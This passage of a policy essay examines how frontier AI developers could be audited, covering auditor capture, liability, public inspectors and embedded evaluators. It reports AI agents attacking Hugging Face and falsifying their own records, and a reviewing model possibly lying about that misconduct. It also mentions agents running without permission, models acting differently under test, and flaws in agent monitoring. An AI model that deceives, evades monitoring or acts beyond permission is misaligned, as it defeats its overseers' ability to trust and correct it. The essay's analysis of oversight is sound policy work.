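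The audited company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

The board's inspectors still find many poor audits. Its staff reported that in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. Even when an auditor gathered too little evidence, the company's accounts may have been correct.

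The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley is harder to measure than that of the Gujarat reform because the law was not applied to companies at random. But the inspections do reveal failures that investors could not have found by reading an audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

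Credit ratings provide more direct evidence that payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### What AI evaluators say about the pressure

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's register of auditors, says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" because they want developers to let them back in. Her account is second-hand, but it matches the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to California senators.

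METR has described how that pressure affected its own work. In early 2026, it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human permission. The companies could not block the final report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that they could remove their own confidential information. Until they had approved what METR could use, they could also leave the project without the public being told.

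METR wanted to keep good working relationships, so it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim can be good practice, but a reader trying to find out which company has the weakest safeguards would want those comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

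### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms:

- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to run AI models.
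- The investigation covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack were out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation.

The credits paid for AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for the team to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading, and it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

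TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) concluded that the same company had supplied the tool, funded the work and been its subject. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who criticised the use of "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". A version of the report was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One reader there argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite METR back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team to return when its data proved incomplete.

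METR answered part of this criticism in its report. It acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its drafting and redactions. It still stands by its findings and says OpenAI was forthcoming. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had worked out how to falsify parts of their own records. These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which is fair evidence that METR did not simply protect the company.

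The credits were probably a smaller problem than OpenAI's control over the scope. METR could not pay salaries with them, and OpenAI could have lent the same computing power to an auditor with a legal right to use it. But an outsider who is not allowed to examine the company's plan to prevent another attack cannot tell the public whether that plan is any good. The choice of model is easier to fix, because an investigator could run an openly available model on OpenAI's premises. That would avoid both relying on OpenAI's model and sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

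METR has stronger financial safeguards than most firms that sell audits could adopt. Donations provide most of its income, it accepts no money from AI companies, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot mitigate. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR was previously open to some of these donations within limits, as its founder, Beth Barnes, described in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

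Donor funding does not end METR's dependence on developers for access, however. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a rule against staff commenting on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. Some such rule is necessary if companies are to share secrets, but it means that some of the best-informed outsiders can say little about what they have seen unless it appears in an official report.

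### Which remedies would help most?

Several proposals would make auditors less dependent on developers, but each leaves some of the pressure in place.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on side work | Fear of losing consulting income | The audit fee remains |
| Waiting periods before changing sides | Hope of a job with the client | Excludes some of the few experts |
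| Pooled payment | Fear of losing the fee | The developer may still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by the state | Fear of losing the client | Needs enough qualified auditors |
| Back-checks | Temptation to skip work or soften facts | Works poorly for matters of judgement |
| Legal right of access | Fear of exclusion | Staff can still cooperate slowly |

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if a developer could still choose which auditor received the money, that auditor would have nearly the same reason to please it, so pooled payment works best when someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

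Random assignment among three auditors would not add much variety, but it would stop Larkfield from dismissing its assigned auditor. A simpler first step would be to appoint each auditor for three years at a fixed fee and let Larkfield end the contract early only with the state's approval. The auditor would then be safe from dismissal when it wrote its first two reports, though it might still want Larkfield to hire it again. A ban on immediate reappointment would remove that incentive once there were enough auditors to rotate.

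Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and for companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If two groups could examine the same safeguard, a group that left out a serious weakness would risk the other reporting it.

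An auditor also needs a safe way to report pressure from the developer. The experts who advised Newsom recommended extending California's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Depending on the wording, this could protect a Fenlab staff member who told the state that Larkfield had demanded a softer report.

A legal mandate can make auditors' access more secure, but it may also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. This is a stronger reason to specify auditors' access to staff and systems in detail than to keep audits voluntary, because a company that would do only the minimum under a law might not hire an auditor at all without one.

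### Who could sue the auditor?

Suppose Northgate reports that Larkfield ran both safeguard tests, but Northgate never opened the logs and one test did not happen. Criminals later use the model to wreck a factory.

**Larkfield** could sue Northgate for breach of contract or negligence. But its claim would be weak, because Larkfield should have known that it had skipped the test itself. It would also be unlikely to sue if it had wanted a lenient audit. If the disaster bankrupted Larkfield, the people managing its remaining assets might be much more willing to sue.

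If Northgate were careless, Illinois could do little because it has no penalties for auditors, and California could only remove Northgate from its register. Either state might use general consumer-protection law if Northgate knowingly sold a false report.

The factory's owner never hired Northgate, so the owner would have to rely on negligence law, which varies by state. American courts have long limited when strangers who lost money after relying on an audit can sue the accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court worried about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

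Courts may be more willing to hear a claim for physical damage. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes when someone who carelessly performs a service meant to protect others can be liable to the people harmed. A safety audit might count as such a service, but an auditor that had agreed only to check compliance could argue that it never undertook to protect the factory.

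The owner would also have to prove that a competent audit would have prevented the damage. If criminals attacked the factory in November and Northgate's report was not due until March, the bad report did not cause the attack. Even a correct report might not have prevented the damage, because an Illinois auditor cannot withdraw a model from the market. This makes auditors of AI developers harder to sue than inspectors who can shut down an unsafe machine.

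### Penalties, insurance and liability caps

Damages are a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Suppose Fenlab earns $1 million a year auditing the developer Larkfield, and a careless report adds a 1 in 500 chance of an accident that causes $200 million in damage. If a court would hold Fenlab responsible for 10% of the damage, or $20 million, its expected liability is $40,000. If Fenlab has only $2 million in assets, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is $4,000. Both figures are much smaller than its annual fee.

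A fine much smaller than the possible damages would have a greater effect if it were much more likely. If inspectors back-checked 20% of audits and fined Fenlab $500,000 for claiming to have done tests it had not done, the expected fine would be $100,000, which is 25 times Fenlab's expected loss from a lawsuit. Losing its licence would cost it even more.

The state should penalize auditors for failures they could have avoided, such as not opening the logs. If it fined them whenever a model they had judged safe caused harm, they would have good reason to refuse to reach a conclusion, as many auditors of online platforms have done when a platform's compliance with a duty was under investigation. A penalty that could destroy an audit firm may also be hard to use. Arthur Andersen's collapse left most large public companies with four big firms to choose from, and a prosecutor might hesitate to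 reduce that number to three.

Compulsory insurance would give the factory's owner a better chance of compensation. An insurer could also refuse to cover an auditor that skipped tests, or charge it more. But insurance would protect Fenlab from some of the cost of its own mistakes. With no past AI catastrophes to base a price on, an insurer would also struggle to set one, and might exclude catastrophes from the policy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for AI exclusions quickly, and to require explicit AI coverage from frontier companies that sell to the government. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a professional interest in such insurance.

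A developer's insurer could also choose the auditor. The insurer would lose money if the auditor missed a serious danger, so it would have less reason than the developer to want a lenient report. However, an insurer whose payout was capped at $100 million would have little financial reason to care whether an accident caused $1 billion or $10 billion in damage.

A cap on liability could persuade small firms to take on audits that might otherwise ruin them. If Fenlab's contract limited its liability to three times its fee, Larkfield could normally recover no more than $3 million. The factory's owner did not sign that contract, so only a law could limit its claim in the same way. Such a law would leave the owner to bear losses it did nothing to cause. Legislators who want more auditors could reasonably cap liability for ordinary mistakes and require insurance up to the cap, but they should leave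 reckless and dishonest auditors fully liable.

### Should a clean audit protect the developer in court?

California considered giving certified developers legal protection before it passed SB 813. Under the final text, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. Legislators elsewhere could still choose stronger protection.

Supporters can argue that protection gives developers a reason to hire auditors. Without it, Larkfield might pay for a thorough review and the factory's lawyers might then quote its criticisms in court, while a rival that avoided audits would have no such document to hand over. Protection would also give a careful developer more certainty about what it must do to avoid liability. The incentive to hire auditors is most useful where audits are voluntary. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor whether or not they receive protection.

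The main danger, as in California's first version, is that protection from liability rewards lenient auditors. Suppose Larkfield faces a 1 in 200 chance each year of having to pay $2 billion in damages. A certificate that blocked every such claim would save it an expected $10 million a year, ten times Fenlab's fee.

How much an audit should protect a developer in court also depends on the type of audit. Brackwell, the hypothetical developer with the vague framework, passed its compliance audit even though about 9% of attacks got past its filter. If that audit protected Brackwell in court, the company would have written its own legal standard of care. Only an adequacy review against standards set by someone else could justify much protection.

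A narrow presumption would be easier to defend. A court could start by assuming that Larkfield took reasonable care with a particular risk if an auditor that Larkfield had not chosen found the safeguards adequate, and Larkfield had disclosed everything relevant and followed the auditor's recommendations. The factory's owner could still win by proving that Larkfield was careless. The presumption should lapse when Larkfield makes a material change to the model, because the auditor would not have examined the new version.

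Brundage and colleagues propose a different protection, a "safe harbor" for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would apply it only when auditors follow established best practices, and would design it to avoid a gap in liability. It could protect a Fenlab researcher whom Larkfield threatened to sue for testing its filter, without excusing Larkfield for the damage to the factory.

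## Should a regulator inspect developers itself?

A public inspector does not depend on the developer's fee and, with the right legal powers, can enter without its permission. That removes two of the main pressures on private auditors. But governments struggle to hire people who can judge a frontier model, and public inspectors can also be too lenient with an industry. The best arrangement is probably for private specialists to do much of the testing and for a public body to have the power to enter, repeat their work and order changes.

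### Three ways to divide the work

In direct inspection, public employees examine the developer. In a supervised audit, private auditors examine the developer, and a public body licenses the auditors, inspects their finished work and can punish them. In a lightly supervised audit, the developer hires an auditor, and no public body routinely checks the auditor's work.

The Illinois law provides for lightly supervised audits. The adequacy reviews in the federal FRONTIER Act would be supervised, and the EU's AI Office can inspect models directly.

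| | Direct inspection | Supervised audit | Lightly supervised audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Hard to recruit, but inspectors can compare companies | Private specialists, plus a smaller public team | Private specialists of unknown quality |
| Pay | Government salaries | Market rates for auditors | Market rates |
| Speed | Slow to set up, quick to enter afterwards | Delayed by licensing | Quickest to start |
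| Access to secrets | Legal right | Legal right, if the law gives one | Often negotiated |
| Legal powers | Can include orders and fines | The public body can act on auditors' findings | Attorney General or private lawsuits |
| Main source of capture | Politics and future jobs | Fees, politics and future jobs | Fees and access |
| Public accountability | Legislature, courts and records laws | The same, for the public body only | Whatever the developer or auditor publishes |

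Pay is the most obvious problem for direct inspection. Most US federal employees on the ordinary pay scale cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Private nonprofits have more freedom to set salaries. One such nonprofit, METR, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Public inspectors see more than one developer, so they may still learn things that a better-paid auditor with one client cannot. If an inspector had watched Ashdown, the invented developer with the strict framework, run 1,000 attacks on its filter, they would immediately ask why Brackwell tested only two of its eight models.

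It is less clear who would keep secrets better. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Having inspectors read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of leaks under any of the three designs.

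A regulator that inspects developers itself needs a duty to publish, just as a private auditor does, because public bodies can also be secretive. Nolan (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a framework for evaluating AI models, but would not publish it. Critics feared that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-authored the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

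### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They are federal employees with offices at the plant, and they can walk around it without notice, read its records and watch its staff at work. Plant owners pay most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees, but an owner cannot choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a harsh report. The commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

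This system failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general found that officials had let the plant run past the date by which staff wanted it inspected, largely to limit the owner's financial losses. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that the commission should have identified or prevented the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

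So an inspector on site can miss a serious danger, and a regulator that takes no optional fees can still worry about a company's income. But the commission had the power to keep the plant closed, and the owner could not restart it for two years. An Illinois auditor who found an equally serious danger at an AI developer could only record it.

### What went wrong with Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on the companies it regulates. It authorises manufacturers' employees to approve many parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. In 2019, its acting head told senators that ending this practice would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

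By then, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the agency had failed to pass on what they knew. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the system, and described the result as catastrophic. The authorised representatives who knew about the test did not tell the FAA.

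An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of those employees. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020. Congress kept it but tightened the rules that December, for example by giving the FAA a say over which individuals could act on its behalf.

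Boeing's representatives were its own employees, so they were less independent than an outside auditor would be. The case is therefore weak evidence against private audits in general. It is better evidence about supervision, because the FAA had legal authority over Boeing but depended on Boeing's staff to tell it what had changed. An AI regulator that reads only auditors' reports would similarly depend on the auditors, so it would need to read some test logs itself.

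Direct inspection should also be much cheaper for AI than for aircraft, because so few companies train frontier models. If ten developers each had six resident inspectors, and each inspector cost $500,000 a year including support, the total would be $30 million a year, though recruiting 60 suitable people would be harder than funding them.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious kind of supervised private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It has four steps:

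1. The government decides what outcomes it wants.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods for achieving them.
3. Every AI developer must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks the outcomes and can take away the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Unlike ordinary auditors, who apply criteria set by others, these private regulators would write the technical requirements themselves. In Hadfield and Clark's banking example, the government sets a minimum level of consumer access to credit, and the private regulator works out how banks should meet it. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), allows both companies and nonprofits to act as regulators.

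Private regulators can pay market salaries and replace a bad test without waiting for a new regulation. They would also profit from finding a cheaper way to reach the same outcome. The government could concentrate on deciding how much risk to accept, which is a political choice, and leave most of the engineering to specialists.

The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose the accounting firm Northgate and the research firm Fenlab, both invented, hold licences. Northgate approves filters after a two-week test, while Fenlab requires ten weeks. A developer, Larkfield, saves eight weeks by choosing Northgate, and Fenlab soon has to shorten its test or lose its customers.

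Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each must show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government sets in order to get and keep a licence. If the government required filters to let through less than 1% of attacks, and its own test found that Larkfield's filters let through 3%, Northgate could lose its licence. Northgate could still compete by finding a cheaper way to meet the 1% limit.

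This answer works when the government can measure the outcome, but it cannot do that directly for catastrophes. Suppose Northgate's customers together have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and Fenlab's have a 1 in 1,000 chance. After five years, Northgate would have a 95% chance of still having a clean record, and Fenlab a 99.5% chance. Officials would probably see two clean records, even though one regulator's customers were ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the other's.

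They would have to use substitutes, such as the failure rate of a filter or the number of smaller incidents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a related proposal, suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets for incidents that cause injury or property damage. Incident counts would help measure the risk of common failures, but a company might have very few small accidents and still be badly prepared for a large one. Using these counts would also reward a regulator whose customers were slow to report incidents.

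*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to examine how a government should pay private regulators. It warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers would learn to adjust to how hard their regulator was looking, leaving the regulator little reason to improve its methods. It recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. The model assumes a government strong enough to make every developer use a regulator. The scheme also requires someone to discover what a regulator missed, so the government would need its own inspectors.

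Officials might also hesitate to close a licensed regulator if there were only two or three, as they might with a large accounting firm. Another problem is that many of the people qualified to work for a private regulator would come from the companies it oversees. The 2025 framework suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry jobs off a regulator's board, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. It also points out that Clark's company, Anthropic, would be regulated under its proposal. Anthropic could benefit from a lenient system, though that does not make his argument wrong.

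California may adopt something close to this model. Hadfield advised on the state's November report, which recommends licensing private verifiers.

### Government testers without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build technical expertise before it has a regulator. The institute is part of the UK's science and technology department, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. In 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

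The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary. CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It extended them to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

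The British institute does not depend on audit fees, but it still needs companies to give it access. A company that disliked its findings could offer less access next time, which is the pressure METR describes. The institute also evaluates models and safeguards rather than auditing companies, so it might never learn that Larkfield had skipped a test. Legal rights to see models and records would fix much of this and let the government use experts it already employs.

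### The California commission that never reached the ballot

A proposed California ballot measure would have created a public body with far stronger powers. Alexander Oldham filed the initiative, numbered 25-0034, on 1 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of ballot measures for the state, describes a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. The commission would have:

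- certified each frontier AI company every year, after reviewing its plan for preventing harms such as loss of human control and job losses
- reviewed planned increases in a system's capabilities, and delayed them in limited circumstances
- carried out investigations and audits
- certified independent evaluators
- issued emergency orders to prevent an imminent catastrophe

Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California. A developer that earned $5 billion there could have been fined up to $1 billion, compared with the Illinois maximum of $3 million. Executives could have faced personal penalties and, for some wilful violations, two to six years in prison.

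The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would generally have paid. One charge was an annual assessment of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, which at the maximum rate would raise $30 million from $6 billion in revenue. Unlike an audit fee, the charge would have given companies no influence over who examined them.

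The measure was cleared for signature gathering on 4 February 2026 (California Secretary of State, 2026), but it was not on the November ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*), so voters never decided on it. Money may have been an obstacle, since the average California initiative campaign in 2024 cost nearly $8.5 million.

The proposal's one clear weakness as a safety law was that the same seven people would have handled both catastrophic risk and AI's effect on jobs, which require different expertise and attract different political pressure. A narrower commission would have been easier to staff and to judge.

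### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

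Amodei also said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

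The agreements that followed differ a great deal.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged information; normally no model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
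| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is fairly close to the pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

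Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was harder to defend. In September, it named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and said it would pay for the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. An open letter from evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

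OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are better than in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding looks bad. But Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

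OpenAI's outside assessors have much less access than its employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

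Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap. Checking this was the first job in Amodei's description, and it is also the main job of an Illinois auditor.

It is too early to judge the results. Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Since the pledges, METR has published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report. On 22 October, it also reported that two outside researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Those findings are useful, but METR had done similar work at Anthropic before anyone promised employee-like access.

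According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose them or narrow their assignment. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A law could keep the same specialists working inside the company but let a public body appoint them, set the scope of their work and receive their full findings.

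## Is it too early to require audits?

It is not too early to require auditors to check facts, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before it released a model, because they can do so with methods that accountants already use. Auditors cannot yet judge reliably whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, because there is no agreed way to measure that risk.

### The case for waiting

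Business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce have objected that legislators are creating duties for auditors before anyone has written the standards. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, must hire an auditor in 2028. The auditor has no agreed way to judge a filter on pathogen questions, so it examines what it can document, such as policies, minutes and signatures. Larkfield's engineers spend weeks producing more of these when they could have been improving the filter. The auditor concludes that Larkfield substantially complied, and customers take this to mean that the model is safe.

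The first auditors could also become hard to replace. Their templates would become standard, and a newcomer with a better test would have to persuade cautious clients to leave a familiar firm. Three accounting firms did most of the EU's first platform audits.

Some people who want audits share these worries. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. The underlying science is also weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford says that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to learn from test results how a model will behave in other settings. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, and may behave differently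 when they do.

But imperfect tests can still be useful. Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not cheat on tasks to pursue a longer-term goal, which he called "really good news".

### The case for starting now

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a 2030 audit requirement to SB 53, later dropped, it expected the requirement to help a "nascent industry" of auditors grow. James and Chase Malackowski make a similar argument about the Illinois law in The Korea Times. They accept that the law describes "a profession that does not exist", but see that as a normal stage for a new technology. They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from demand for audits.

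The EU's platform audits support only part of this argument. Firms came forward to do the audits, but they had no agreed criteria to audit against. Requiring audits seems to attract auditors much faster than it leads to shared standards.

The other main argument is that serious harm could occur before better evidence is available. The committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, which describes a dilemma. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. An unnecessary audit might waste a few million dollars, while a missed danger could kill thousands of people. This difference is a good reason to act early, but only if auditors have a reasonable chance of finding the danger.

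Waiting also lets developers set the terms of outside evaluations. Experts told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that without standards and legislation the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

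A law that specified what staff may tell an auditor would make disputes like the one at OpenAI in October 2026 easier to settle. The company dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

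### What standards exist in December 2026

Auditors have standards for conducting an audit and for how a company should organise its management of AI, but no accepted standard for how well a frontier developer must control catastrophic risk.

Accountants can use ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts. It covers evidence, independence and the wording of conclusions, but someone else has to supply the criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and a 2025 companion, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify against it. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, so outside auditors have already examined a frontier developer's management of AI. But ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, and it does not, for example, limit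 how often a filter for pathogen questions may fail.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a draft standard on testing AI, which it will submit to international standards bodies. NIST expects to avoid prescribing specific methods because they are changing quickly. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. NIST (2026) also mentions a draft guide to automated benchmark tests from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

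NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026. The guide focuses on existing automated evaluations, such as multiple-choice tests of what a model can do (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI (2026) says the network's guidance is meant to support the growing number of third-party evaluators. The institutes still have to settle basic questions that came up in their discussions, such as what evaluators should test first, what they should publish, and how flexible a report template should be (UK AISI, 2026).

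Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes how a new network of independent evaluation organisations released its own standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, used AEF-1 to disclose the conditions of its work on OpenAI's Astra model. The standard says that an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four, even after narrowing its scope. Readers could see the shortfall because of the standard, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

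Developers have published guidance too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons from testing capabilities and safeguards, and the company hopes these lessons will inform emerging standards. Developers know a lot about what makes a test valid, but they should not write the final criteria for their own audits.

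| Source | What an auditor could use | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISAE 3000 | Rules on evidence and conclusions | The criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI in a company | Acceptable catastrophic risk |
| NIST's planned draft | A general structure for testing | Specific methods |
| NAAIMES guide | Good practice for automated tests | Management of the company |
| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions and disclosures | Whether the safeguards are good enough |

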